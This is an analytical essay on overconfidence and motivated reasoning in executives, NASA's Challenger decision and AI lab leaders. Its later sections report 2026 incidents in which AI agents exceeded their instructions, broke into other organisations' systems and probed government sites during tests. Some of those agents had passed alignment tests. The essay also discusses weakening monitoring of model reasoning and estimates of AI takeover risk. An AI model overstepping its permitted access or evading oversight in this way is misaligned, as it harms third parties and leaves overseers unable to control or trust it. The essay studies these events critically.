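If a large company does badly, its chief executive's shares fall in value and his career suffers. He usually also holds options, which let him buy the company's shares at a fixed price for up to ten years. Once the market price is well above the fixed price, a cautious person would use the options, sell the shares and spread the money across other investments. In *CEO Overconfidence and Corporate Investment*, Malmendier and Tate (2004) studied 477 large American companies from 1980 to 1994, and classed a chief executive as overconfident if he ever kept an option until its final year. By this measure, 85 of 661 chief executives (13%) were overconfident.

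Malmendier and Tate looked at options that a cautious person would have exercised by the fifth year. Executives who kept them did no better on average than if they had cashed in and bought an index fund, which suggests they weren't holding on because they knew something the market didn't.

Overconfident chief executives also ran their companies differently, spending more on new projects when the company had spare cash and cutting back when it didn't. Malmendier and Tate argue that such an executive thinks the market undervalues his shares, so he won't sell new ones to raise money but spends freely when the company already has cash. In a later paper, *Who makes acquisitions?* (2008), they report that overconfident chief executives had 65% higher odds of buying another company. Investors marked the share price down by 0.90% when these deals were announced, compared with 0.12% for other chief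 executives' deals.

It is harder to say how common overconfidence is. Malmendier and Tate classed 58 of 113 chief executives as overconfident on one of their two other measures and 97 of 158 on the other, but each measure covered only a selected group. Bayat, in *Does CEOs holding of vested options measure overconfidence*, rejects the whole approach of inferring overconfidence from option holdings, citing evidence that company and market conditions do much to determine when executives exercise their options.

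In *What Is CEO Overconfidence?* (2020), Kaplan, Sorensen and Zakolyukina checked the option measure against personality, using reports from four-hour interviews with candidates for management jobs. Of these candidates, 67 went on to run public companies, and nine of the 67 kept an option until its final year. The interviewers had rated those nine lower than the others on traits including listening, openness to criticism and analytical skill. This supports the measure, but nine people is a small sample, and the interviewers didn't rate overconfidence itself.

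### Finance chiefs who are too sure

In *Managerial Miscalibration*, Ben-David, Graham and Harvey measured executives' beliefs more directly. Every quarter from 2001 to 2011, they asked American executives, most of them chief financial officers, to forecast the stock market's return over the next year. Each also gave a low figure that they thought the return had a 1-in-10 chance of falling below, and a high figure that they thought it had a 1-in-10 chance of exceeding. The actual return should therefore have fallen between the two figures 80% of the time, but it did so in 36% of more than 13,300 forecasts.

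That percentage is less reliable than the number of forecasts suggests. Everyone who answered in the same quarter forecast the same return, so one extraordinary year could make hundreds of people wrong. In early 2008, all 280 respondents gave ranges that missed the actual return. The width of the ranges is better evidence. The average range spanned 14.5 percentage points, whereas the middle 80% of past yearly returns spanned 42.2, and only 3.4% of executives gave a range that wide. Only 5–8% of the executives invited each quarter replied, so the results may not represent all of them.

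These executives were overconfident but not optimistic. Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues (2020), in *The Persistence of Miscalibration*, extended the survey and found that the executives' forecasts averaged a 5.0% return, the same as the market's actual average. But their ranges implied a standard deviation of 5.5 percentage points, when the actual figure was 17.1. Someone with those beliefs would be right about the average return but badly underestimate the chance of a disaster. If returns follow a bell curve, they would put the chance of a fall of 15% or more in a given year at about 1 in 7,000, when the actual standard deviation makes it about 1 in 8.

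Experience helped only a little. After a return fell outside an executive's range, the next range was about 2 percentage points wider. The adjustment shrank with each miss, and by the ninth there was none. The executives whose ranges were furthest off at the start adjusted least. The executives learned every year whether they had been right, which is far more feedback than anyone gets about the risk of human extinction.

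Finance chiefs who were overconfident about the market, giving narrow ranges in their forecasts, also gave narrow ranges for their own companies' projects. Their companies tended to invest and borrow more, though Ben-David and colleagues could not establish that overconfidence was the cause.

### Did mortgage insiders see the crash coming?

In the years before 2007, American banks bundled home loans into securities and sold them to investors. House prices then collapsed and many of the securities failed. The work of a banker who sold them would have looked the same whether he believed they were sound or knew better and wanted his bonus.

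Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014), in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, separated the two explanations by looking at the homes these people bought for themselves. A banker earns no bonus for buying a second home, and he loses money if prices fall. A banker who expected a crash should therefore have sold, or at least not bought more, whatever he was telling clients. The researchers used public records to trace the homes of 400 mid-level managers from the guest list of a 2006 industry conference in Las Vegas. For comparison, they did the same for 400 financial analysts who covered other industries and 400 lawyers who did not specialise in property.

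The table shows how often homeowners in each group bought an additional home or moved to a more expensive one, per 100 homeowners.

| Year | Mortgage-securities managers | Financial analysts | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 9.7 | 8.1 | 5.4 |
| 2005 | 12.1 | 7.0 | 8.2 |
| 2006 | 7.3 | 6.5 | 6.2 |

The managers bought more than either comparison group in all three years, and they were no quicker to sell before the crash. After adjustment for age and the number of homes already owned, only the 2005 gap with the analysts was statistically clear. The study is therefore better evidence that insiders were not cautious than that they were unusually keen to buy.

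Cheng and colleagues also compared managers at firms that issued the securities with managers at firms that bought them. The issuers' managers should have been the most likely to know the securities were bad, but their trading in their own homes turned out worse, by about 6 percentage points, measured against keeping the homes they had owned in 2000.

Big bonuses could have led people to buy homes even if they were worried. But the analysts worked for similar firms and had good years too. The mortgage managers didn't buy more cautiously relative to their incomes, and they sold many of their boom-time purchases within a few years, which suggests they had expected the bonuses to last. Cheng and colleagues couldn't see people's other investments, so some managers may have bet against housing elsewhere, though this was difficult and expensive.

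The result is evidence against the view that the typical insider foresaw the crash and kept selling for the bonus. Bonuses may still have played a part, because people paid to sell mortgages may come to believe that mortgages are a sound investment, just as the negotiators in the experiment by Babcock and colleagues came to believe in the side they had been given. Cheng and colleagues say that their tests can't show why the managers missed the bubble, and that even a perfectly rational person might have missed it.

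The study also doesn't show that everyone thought the loans were good. Lawsuits later uncovered emails in which people in the business called the securities garbage. Someone could think that about a particular product and still not expect house prices to fall across the country. Foote and colleagues (2012), whose work Bénabou (2013) summarises in *Groupthink*, similarly found from the banks' own research that their analysts understood fairly well what a fall in house prices would do to the securities. The analysts thought such a fall very unlikely, even after prices had started falling nationwide.

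### Why overconfident people reach the top

*Behavioral Corporate Finance*, a review of research on chief executives' careers, concludes that selection, learning and market discipline have not been enough to weed out people with poor judgement. Selection may even make the problem worse. Ben-David and colleagues cite a model by Goel and Thakor (2008) in which overconfident managers take big risks and are either promoted or fired, while everyone else stays in the middle.

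In an invented example, a company has 100 cautious managers, whose projects each earn 5, and 100 bold ones, whose projects earn 30 one time in ten and otherwise lose 2. The bold managers earn only 1.2 on average, but about ten of them will earn 30, the best result in the company. A board that promotes on results will choose its next chief executive from among them.

People with a realistic view of the odds may never start a company, so founders may be unusually optimistic. In Cooper, Woo and Dunkelberg's 1988 survey of 2,994 American entrepreneurs, 81% put their chance of success at 70% or more, and a third thought they were certain to succeed. They had already started their businesses, so some of this confidence may have come after they decided to do so. Similar selection could have shaped who runs the AI labs.

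Boards and investors may also want an optimist. An investor who backs fifty start-ups can lose no more than his stake in each, and one great success can pay for all the failures, so he may be better off if every founder is overconfident and works accordingly. That reasoning leaves out the people the product harms, who are exposed to the risk by the founder's optimism but get no share of the winnings.

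Paying an overconfident executive in shares doesn't solve this. Malmendier and Tate point out that he already thinks he is doing what is best for shareholders, so stronger incentives to do it won't change his mind. They suggest a more active board or limits on how he can spend the company's cash.

### How bad news gets lost on the way up

Executives with good judgement can still be wrong if nobody tells them what is happening. In 1970 the psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser reported an experiment in which students had to tell a stranger to phone home about either good or bad news. Students were less likely to pass on the full message when the news was bad, even though they had not caused it and would not suffer from it. Rosen and Tesser called this the MUM effect, from "keeping mum about undesirable messages".

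An employee has much more to lose than those students did, particularly if the bad news is about her own work or her boss's favourite project. Small omissions by individual managers also add up. Suppose news has to pass through four layers of management, and each layer passes on 80% of the warnings and 95% of the good news it receives. The chief executive then hears 81% of the good news but only 41% of the warnings.

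Golman and colleagues cite three studies in which managers avoided hearing arguments against decisions they had provisionally made. They also note that leaders who don't tolerate criticism lose information they could use to improve, and that the people who most need feedback are often the most likely to avoid it. If the nine overconfident chief executives in Kaplan and colleagues' study really were poor listeners, their staff may have had little reason to speak up.

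### How denial can spread

News can also reach everyone and still have no effect. In 1972 the psychologist Irving Janis used the term "groupthink" for what he saw in disastrous policy decisions such as the Bay of Pigs invasion, including pressure on dissenters and an illusion that everyone agreed. Later researchers criticised his reading of those cases. The economist Roland Bénabou built a mathematical model that produces much the same behaviour without any pressure to conform. Everyone in the model sees the same warning and decides privately whether to take it seriously, without copying others or inferring anything from what they do.

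People in the model get utility directly from their beliefs. Accepting a warning improves their decisions but fills them with dread, so they may explain it away to feel better and carry on with a bad project. Their choice depends on what everyone else does, because other people's actions partly determine what happens to them.

A simplified version of the model, with invented numbers, shows how. When everyone on a team works on a project, each member gains 10 if the project is sound and loses 10 if it is flawed. A fifth of that gain or loss comes from the member's own work and the rest from colleagues' work. The effort of working on the project subtracts 1 from a member's payoff. The team then receives a warning that the project is flawed.

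Denial leaves a team member 3 units worse off in practical terms whatever her colleagues do, because she wastes 1 unit of effort and her own work adds 2 to her losses. The emotional benefit varies with what her colleagues do. Suppose feelings count for a quarter as much as results.

- If her colleagues have accepted the warning and stopped, accepting it means looking forward to 0. Denying it means looking forward to 10. That is worth a quarter of 10, or 2.5, which is less than 3, so she accepts the warning.
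- If her colleagues are carrying on, accepting the warning means expecting to lose 8 because of them, and there is nothing she can do about it. Denying it still means looking forward to 10. That is worth a quarter of 18, or 4.5, which is more than 3, so she denies it too.

The same people with the same evidence can therefore settle into either realism or denial. Bénabou calls this "Mutually Assured Delusion". It happens only when people's denial harms their colleagues. If a flawed project would still do the team some good, colleagues who stay optimistic and keep working on it make the truth easier to bear, and denial doesn't spread. Bénabou's example is a bank making ordinary mortgages, which remain profitable in a mild recession. He suggests this is why optimism can be valuable when a company is starting out and dangerous once it has grown and the stakes are higher.

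According to the model, denial spreads most easily in ventures that will probably succeed but have a small chance of ending in disaster, especially where people can't easily leave. Bénabou's examples include new and complex technologies. Beliefs also spread from bosses to their staff, because a deluded boss can do more harm to her staff than they can do to her. Worse news can shock a group out of denial, but when people's fates are closely tied, it can also push a realistic group into denial.

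The model also explains why organisations promise to protect dissenters and then punish them. Before any bad news arrives, everyone can see that a dissenter might save them from a serious mistake. Once it has arrived and the group is in denial, they punish the dissenter because listening to them makes everyone miserable.

This shows that denial could spread among people who each have a reason for it, but not that it does. Bénabou acknowledged that nobody had formally studied motivated thinking across a whole firm or market, and he relied on case studies and official inquiries, including those into the losses of the space shuttles *Challenger* and *Columbia*. The housing study fits his account, since the people with the most at stake in house prices were the least cautious, but it would also fit an honest mistake common in the industry.

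### The *Challenger* launch

*Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets. Rubber O-rings should have sealed the joint, but rubber stiffens in the cold, and no shuttle had ever launched on such a cold day.

The physicist Richard Feynman sat on the Rogers Commission, which investigated the Challenger accident, and wrote an appendix to its report. People at NASA gave him estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on a given flight that ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. The higher figures came from working engineers and the lowest from managers. Feynman pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. But of nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets, 121 had failed, and Feynman thought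 1 in 50 was a reasonable figure for a mature design. NASA flew 135 shuttle missions before retiring the fleet in 2011 and lost two shuttles, or about 1 in every 68 missions.

Feynman spoke to the engineers after the accident, so hindsight may have made them more pessimistic, but the thousandfold gap between their estimates and the managers' still needs explaining. He suggested that the managers may have quoted a tiny risk to protect government funding, or may have believed the figure, in which case they were hardly communicating with their own engineers.

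Communication failed on the night before the Challenger launch. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised NASA on a conference call not to launch below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest previous launch. NASA managers on the call challenged them. Thiokol's managers then asked for a break, overruled their engineers and approved the launch. The Rogers Commission found that the senior NASA officials who made the final decision never heard about the objection.

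The engineers also made a weaker case than they could have. The discussion focused on flights that had come back with damaged O-rings, and some of those had launched in warm weather, so temperature didn't seem to matter much. But NASA and Thiokol already had the figures that the commission cited, which showed heat damage to O-rings on all four flights with joints at 63°F (17°C) or colder and on only three of the twenty warmer ones.

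Bénabou's model fits part of this. The shuttle was a complex technology that usually worked, and the managers' careers depended on it. The engineers' careers also depended on it, but they accepted the warning and argued about it for hours, so any denial at NASA did not spread to everyone.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan gave a different explanation in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She argued that engineers came to accept the damage gradually, without anyone having to deny anything. When a shuttle first came back with a damaged O-ring, in 1981, engineers studied the damage and decided the joint still had a safe margin. When later flights came back with worse damage, they compared it with what they had already accepted and accepted a little more. They reported all this at formal reviews and followed the rules. Vaughan called the process the "normalisation of deviance". The Thiokol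 engineers had taken part in it, which made it harder for them to explain why the Challenger launch was different.

Vaughan's account better explains why careful engineers tolerated the damage for years, but explains less well why managers estimated the risk to be so much lower than their own engineers did. That gap looks more like filtering or wishful thinking. The two accounts overlap, since Feynman also noticed the slipping standards and compared relying on past successes to playing Russian roulette.

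One way to distinguish motivated denial from Vaughan's explanation would be to show the O-ring records to a newcomer whose career depended on the launch and to a veteran with no stake in it. The newcomer should be the one who finds the damage acceptable if motivated denial was the problem, and the veteran if Vaughan is right.

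## Do AI lab leaders avoid or discount evidence of catastrophe?

In 2018 the AI researcher Andrew Critch drafted a list of biases he expected to distort developers' judgement of AI risk, including optimism. An AI system that killed everyone would kill its makers too, so Critch treated extinction as a personal risk of the kind people tend to underrate. He thought developers might believe their own system was safer than other people's. They might also accept that it could harm some people but assume the harm would never be drastic enough to reach the developers themselves.

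Critch wrote the list for a research agenda on AI and human survival, but a prospective co-author wanted it removed because academic AI researchers knew too little cognitive science. He published it some years later. His evidence for optimism bias came largely from studies in which people compare their own risks with their peers', and Harris and Hahn had shown in 2011 that such studies can indicate optimism bias where there is none. Two other items on his list may apply better to developers: people often overrate their control over events, and software teams in particular tend to keep investing in a failing approach.

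No published study appears to have measured any of these biases in lab leaders. The available evidence is what the leaders say and what their companies do.

### Leaders who state the danger themselves

In September 2026, the people running two of the leading labs were announcing bad news, not avoiding it. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), wrote that no lab had solved alignment (getting AI systems to act as people intend) and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He also reported that OpenAI's tests suggested it could rely less and less on its main way of checking on its models, which is to read the reasoning they write out as they work.

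Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes Claude, called for slower progress the same month. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) worried that a swarm of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, could take over the internet within six to twelve months. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that weekend that AI development "should be slower than it otherwise could be" (ABC7 Los Angeles, *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*, 2026). He then told the UN Security Council that no level of catastrophic risk was acceptable, whether people put it at 10% or 0.1% (Stanciuc, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*, 2026).

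Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. He believed Anthropic was trying its best but said it did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people. He was supporting a colleague, Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned and accused both companies of acting irresponsibly.

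These statements rule out the simplest form of avoidance, preferring not to think about the subject at all, but not subtler forms of bias. In the Irish screening study, people who skipped the test tended to deny that it was urgent or to think it didn't apply to them. A person can do both while agreeing that bowel cancer kills people. A lab leader could likewise believe that AI might cause a catastrophe, but that it won't happen this year or be caused by their own lab.

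Amodei's essay contains some evidence against self-exemption. He wrote that Anthropic had had incidents similar to, but less severe than, the one at OpenAI that alarmed him, and that every frontier company should act as if OpenAI's incident had happened to it. Altman's position is harder to assess. Taken literally, his standard would forbid training any model with even a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe, but he asked companies to make a strong case, before training a model, that it will stay under human control. An optimist and a pessimist could both endorse that rule and still disagree about whether any given model meets it.

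### Four explanations for warning and continuing

All four men warned about technology that the companies they worked for went on building. At least four explanations are possible, and each predicts different behaviour.

| Explanation | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Biased private belief | The leader accepts the danger in general but thinks their own lab is an exception, and takes reassuring test results more seriously than equally strong worrying ones |
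| A race in which restraint seems futile | The leader asks for rules that bind every lab, and slows down once rivals do |
| A judgement that the benefits outweigh the risks | The leader would carry on even if every rival stopped, unless a delay made AI much safer |
| Warnings as marketing | The warnings cost the company little, and fade when they threaten sales or invite regulation |

One person can fit several rows. Bias can also affect what a leader believes about the race and the benefits of AI, since it may be comforting to believe that rivals are reckless or that cures are close.

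### Are the warnings marketing?

Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, argues that AI companies respond to evidence of harm by talking about future catastrophe, whereas tobacco companies asked for more research. He says this makes documented harms such as discrimination and deepfakes look small and implies that only the makers can control their creations. He notes that some executives, including Elon Musk, called in March 2023 for a moratorium on new language models and that none of them observed it. His evidence is about who benefited from the warnings, and he can only guess what the executives intended.

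*Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?*, written in late 2024, compared public statements by leaders of the largest technology companies and found that Musk was the only current head who had explicitly called AI a threat to human existence. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chip-maker Nvidia had played the danger down. This is useful evidence against the claim that talk of extinction is good for business, since if it were, the largest companies should have joined in. The evidence is not decisive, because a start-up that needs attention and an established company that needs calm customers could have opposite interests.

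The same article traced how the founders' statements had changed. In 2015 Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In 2023 he said he didn't think everyone would go extinct, and he didn't mention extinction in a 2024 essay on the future of AI. Amodei also sounded more hopeful in 2024. The warnings softened as more money came in, which is the opposite of what we would expect if they were marketing. Perhaps they softened because the founders now had investors and regulators to reassure. The founders might also have drifted sincerely towards a more comfortable belief, or changed their minds for good reasons.

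By September 2026, lab leaders were issuing warnings again. AI agents had recently broken into other organisations' systems during tests, which was new evidence of danger. But *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) also links OpenAI's caution to resignations and to warnings from former researchers that had spread widely online. The evidence and the incentives changed at the same time, so we again can't tell from the change of tone which of them moved the leaders.

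Costly precautions are better evidence of a lab's concern than its statements are. In August 2026, OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that tighter security had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It estimated that its new monitoring used roughly a fifth as much computing power as the activity it monitored. A company that only wanted to sound worried could have saved that money. However, the slowdown may have cost OpenAI less than it seems, because the company was short of computing power and chips not used for training could serve customers instead. Siddiqui reports that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan.

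AI companies' lobbying suggests that their leaders may take catastrophe less seriously than they say. Axios quotes Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, on technology companies that say one thing and pay lobbyists to do the opposite. He cited OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits in several states. A company could fear catastrophe and still oppose a badly written bill. But if it asked for binding rules in general while opposing every bill that would bind it, its stated fear would be hard to believe.

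Marketing probably explains some of the wording and timing of the warnings, but it doesn't explain well why a company would halt its own work or why Hubinger would tell the public that his employer lacks a plan.

### Is it the race?

A leader who thinks it is futile for one lab to hold back should want every lab to hold back, and both chief executives asked for this. Amodei proposed coordination among companies in democratic countries, with government help where the law made it difficult, and then among governments worldwide. Siddiqui reports that Altman, at a staff meeting, raised the idea of a voluntary pause coordinated with rival labs. Because he said this to staff, it is slight evidence against the marketing explanation, though the head of a company that size must expect such remarks to leak.

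The race between labs is a weaker explanation for why a lab would pause on its own. Altman told the Security Council that OpenAI had slowed down on its own before and would do so again, and that a race was no reason for rash decisions. Anyone who thought restraint was completely futile wouldn't pause at all. Perhaps a lab can pause for a few weeks without losing its lead, but not for a few years. If so, the test is whether its leaders would still pause when they expected to lose the lead by doing so.

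Pachocki gave a related reason for continuing. He thought the strongest argument for quickly training much smarter models was the need for defences against other AI, for example to find and fix weaknesses in computer systems before hostile agents exploit them. He added that this must not become an excuse for recklessness. It could easily become one, because each lab's new defensive model is also a more capable system that other labs have to defend against, which gives them the same reason to continue.

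### Do the benefits justify it?

Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he himself survived an early cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. In November, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, so he would apparently object to a pause even if he could get one. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argued similarly that month in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls it imperative to keep building smarter AI while limiting how capable it becomes relative to people.

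Large benefits don't by themselves justify speed, because they would still arrive if development went slower. If advanced AI would save 20 million lives a year, to use an invented figure, a one-year delay would mean 20 million more deaths. That is 0.25% of the about 8 billion people extinction would kill. The delay is therefore justified if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 0.25 percentage points, even if future generations count for nothing. Someone who weighs benefits against risks this way should care most about how much a year's delay would reduce the risk.

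Amodei wrote that slowing down made little sense in 2023, when researchers couldn't learn much about the dangers of stronger models from the weak ones they had, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. As this explanation predicts, his view of delay changed with how useful he thought the extra time would be. His earlier view also suited his company, which was young and trying to catch up.

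The affect heuristic is a reason to treat such judgements with care. In experiments by Finucane and colleagues, people who read only about a technology's benefits tended to lower their estimate of its risks. Amodei's history gives him good reasons to want cures quickly, but the strong feelings behind that wish could also bias his estimate of the danger. His essays discuss the risks at length, so any such effect has not stopped him from seeing them, but we can't tell from the essays whether it has led him to underestimate them.

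### How a little optimism can reverse the decision

Biased judgement is especially harmful when a lab leader believes that a rival would be worse, because a small error can reverse her decision. Suppose she puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% if her lab leads the field and at 12% if a rival does, and she expects the rival to take the lead if she quits. She then thinks that carrying on lowers the risk by two percentage points. If the true figure for her lab is 13%, three points higher than she thought, carrying on raises the risk by one point.

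If she had underestimated the risk from both labs by three points, the true figures would be 13% and 15%, and carrying on would still be the better choice. Carrying on would be the wrong choice only if comparative optimism led her to favour her own lab by more than the two-point gap, and nobody can estimate these risks to within two points. Critch's worry that developers would think their own system safer than others' therefore applies most directly to leaders who justify their work by comparison with a rival.

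The risk could also be 13% even if she is right about how careful her lab is. Suppose her lab's presence in the race makes everyone hurry, which adds three percentage points to the risk. If she leaves that out, she compares 10% with 12% when she should compare 13% with 12%.

The head of the rival lab may make the same comparison and conclude that their own lab is safer. If each leader puts the risk at 10% for their own lab and 12% for the other, at most one of them can be right about which is safer. Suppose that both labs in fact carry a 13% risk at racing speed, and that an agreement to slow down would cut it to 8%, a reduction of five percentage points. A leader who expects to win the race, and puts the risk from their own lab at 10%, would expect a reduction of only two points and so has less reason to accept the drawbacks of slowing down.

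Amodei, who heads Anthropic, wrote that a company that built AI carefully could make the overall risk lower than if it did not exist. His argument depends on rivals copying Anthropic's safety practices as well as on Anthropic being safer than they are. He thinks they copy these practices partly because he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice attracted them. He acknowledges that being ahead accelerates the field and that Anthropic has made many mistakes, but concludes that its record "validates the overall strategy". He is judging his own company, and he gets little feedback on this question because nobody can observe a world without Anthropic. He may be right, but optimism about oneself is hardest to detect in these conditions.

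Amodei also wrote that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that building AI safely was impossible. A stated stopping condition is better than none, but its value depends on what evidence would persuade the people who apply it, who have more to lose from stopping than almost anyone.

### What OpenAI did with bad news in 2026

OpenAI's conduct in 2026 is better evidence than its leaders' statements, because the company had to choose between acting on bad news and explaining it away. It stopped or delayed work several times:

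- In July it let some staff use a model built for long tasks, and saw failures that its tests had missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how it paused access, wrote new tests and then restored limited access.
- After its agents broke into another company's systems during a test, it halted some research and spent two weeks without reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold on 18 August, as OpenAI reported.
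- In September it stopped training its most advanced models after agents again exceeded their instructions. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* dates this pause from 20 September to 1 October. It was the second in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*.
- On 28 September it delayed a new model because its own researchers had raised concerns about security, as Beaumont (2026) reports in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*.

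The pauses are evidence that OpenAI's leaders don't ignore bad news, since an organisation in full denial, like the deluded teams in Bénabou's model, would have carried on. They are weaker evidence that the leaders weigh bad news fairly, because most of this news was hard to dismiss. Few people could dismiss a break-in at another company, just as the investors studied by Sicherman and colleagues didn't look away after the largest losses.

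The delayed model is a better test. Beaumont mentions no outside victim, only researchers' concerns and a company statement that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". OpenAI had to weigh the model's unauthorised behaviour against its increased persistence at completing tasks, which is commercially valuable. A manager looking for an excuse could have called the case borderline and released the model. But OpenAI announced the delay the day before its annual developers' conference and a White House meeting on AI, when it had more reason than usual to look careful.

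Most of these problems also had a workable response, which in Witte's model makes a threat easier to face. OpenAI could isolate its test systems better, widen its monitoring and write new tests. Bad news without a remedy is harder to face, and Pachocki's warning that OpenAI can rely less and less on reading its models' reasoning comes close to that. He published the problem and expected a lack of confidence in monitoring to increasingly hold back progress. He also described several ideas for a remedy and planned to build an automated AI researcher that would help with alignment.

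It would be useful to know how much evidence OpenAI needed to stop training and how much it needed to resume. In the saliva-test experiment, people accepted a welcome result sooner than an unwelcome one. A lab with the same bias would need a serious incident to halt training but only a few good test results to resume it. Beaumont quotes OpenAI's promise to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", but an optimistic lab could become confident too soon. During the pause, the company wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that labs should have to document their safety arguments before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. This would make it easier to compare a lab's standards for stopping and resuming.

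The break-in also raises the question of whether OpenAI had avoided looking. Until then, it had mainly monitored the activities it thought most dangerous, and it acknowledged that it had not monitored every training run in which models used tools. By the criteria of Golman and colleagues, this is active avoidance only if someone knew the information was available and would have declined it even if it were free. The monitoring was expensive, and the company may have misjudged where the danger lay. A record of a proposal for wider monitoring, and of a manager's reason for refusing it, would help show whether this was avoidance.

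Comparing labs by their pauses would be a mistake, since a lab that monitors less will find fewer reasons to stop.

### The hearing in New York

At a New York City Council hearing on 5 October 2026 about the risks of advanced AI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google could not say how big the risk was, according to *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control* (Gioino, 2026). Hubinger gave an estimate, but he was speaking for himself. The companies may be avoiding an estimate so that they don't have to face it. They may also be acting strategically, because a company that has put a figure on a danger will find it harder to say later that it didn't know. Their answer might equally be honest, since there is no accepted method for calculating the figure.

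Former employees gave estimates more readily. Coxon thought it more likely than not that humanity would lose control of AI, and Alex Turner, who had worked at Google DeepMind, put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly one in three. Both had left because they objected to what their companies were doing, so their views are not a fair sample of what staff believe.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who testified under subpoena, made the claim most relevant to bias when he said the industry was unusually likely to end up "mistakenly thinking that it has solved the problem" when it had only patched it. He blamed a culture of moving fast and researchers' poor ability to notice when a model is misaligned, which he expected to get worse. He said the agents that broke into the other company had scored reasonably well on alignment tests, and that OpenAI took days to find out what they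 had done.

A leader who reads every report carefully will still be too optimistic if the tests themselves are too reassuring, and encouraging that leader to face bad news won't help. Motives matter more when the lab decides whether to keep looking for problems, because a team that wants to release a model has little reason to question a test the model has passed. Kokotajlo was describing a future danger as much as a present one, because neither Pachocki nor Hubinger claimed in September that anyone had solved the problem.

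Turner testified that he had objected to a military contract Google was negotiating, and had sent Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, 25 pages of proposed contract language and oversight measures. He said Hassabis passed them to two senior policy executives, who had not finished evaluating them when Google signed. This is only Turner's account, and the contract was not a test of catastrophic risk. But it does show how a company can fail to act on an objection without anyone rejecting it. In such cases, outsiders can't tell whether the people responsible were busy or reluctant.

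Researchers could test for bias in lab leaders more directly. Feynman found the gap between engineers' and managers' estimates at NASA by asking both groups for the same probability. A similar anonymous survey could ask a lab's leaders, engineers and safety staff how likely their own lab is to cause a catastrophe, and how likely a named rival is to cause one. If most people at every lab rated their own as the safest, at least some of them would be wrong. The method that Cheng and colleagues used on mortgage managers is less promising, because it relies on people who expect a crash selling their houses to protect themselves, and no sale would protect a lab leader from extinction.

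## How do policymakers take in bad news, including bad news about AI?

Researchers have run experiments on how mayors, city councillors and civil servants respond to evidence, but nobody has yet run similar experiments on lab leaders. The evidence concerned schools, taxes and care for the elderly, not catastrophe. The results vary. Officials in Brazil paid for evidence and acted on it, while many in Denmark misread a simple table when it went against their politics.

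### Do officials favour good news?

Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, tested 400 people, most of them at workshops or headquarters of the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. About a fifth were policymakers, typically programme officers and mid-level ministry staff, and the rest were researchers or worked for aid agencies. Participants judged how likely it was that an imaginary programme would raise school enrolment by various amounts. They then saw the results of two invented studies, which were randomly either better or worse overall than they had expected, and judged again. The researchers calculated how far each person had moved:

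weight on the new evidence = (new estimate − old estimate) ÷ (study result − old estimate)

If someone expected a rise of 2 percentage points, saw a result of 4 and revised their estimate to 3, they gave the evidence a weight of 0.5. On average, good news got about 0.17 more weight than bad news. But the answers were noisy. When Vivalt and Coville kept only weights between 0 and 1, the gap shrank to about 0.08 or less and was no longer statistically clear.

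The participants also paid too little attention to how precise each study was. In a simulation, someone with both biases who read six studies would think a programme was about 9% more effective than Bayes' rule implies. They would also be too sure of that estimate, with a 95% range 31% narrower than it should be.

Policymakers started with more optimistic expectations than researchers and were more certain of them, despite knowing less about the programmes. But the study found no significant difference in how biased the two groups were when updating their beliefs. It included only about 84 policymakers, so it could have missed a modest difference.

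In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) asked 764 Brazilian municipal officials, nearly half of them mayors, how much a programme for young children would improve cognitive skills in their own municipality. The officials had 100 tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States, and could give some up to learn what a study had found. On average they offered 45 tickets, worth roughly $36, and 99% offered at least one. Those who saw a result moved their estimates about a third of the way towards it, although 28% of officials didn't change theirs at all.

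Hjort and colleagues found no sign that these officials favoured good news, which conflicts with the result from the workshops. Their design may have hidden such a preference, because the good news came mostly from two small studies and the bad news mostly from two large ones. Officials sensibly gave large studies more weight, which would have strengthened their response to bad news and could have offset a preference for good news. Vivalt and Coville assigned good and bad news at random, so their evidence on this point is better, even though their participants were less senior and the programme was imaginary.

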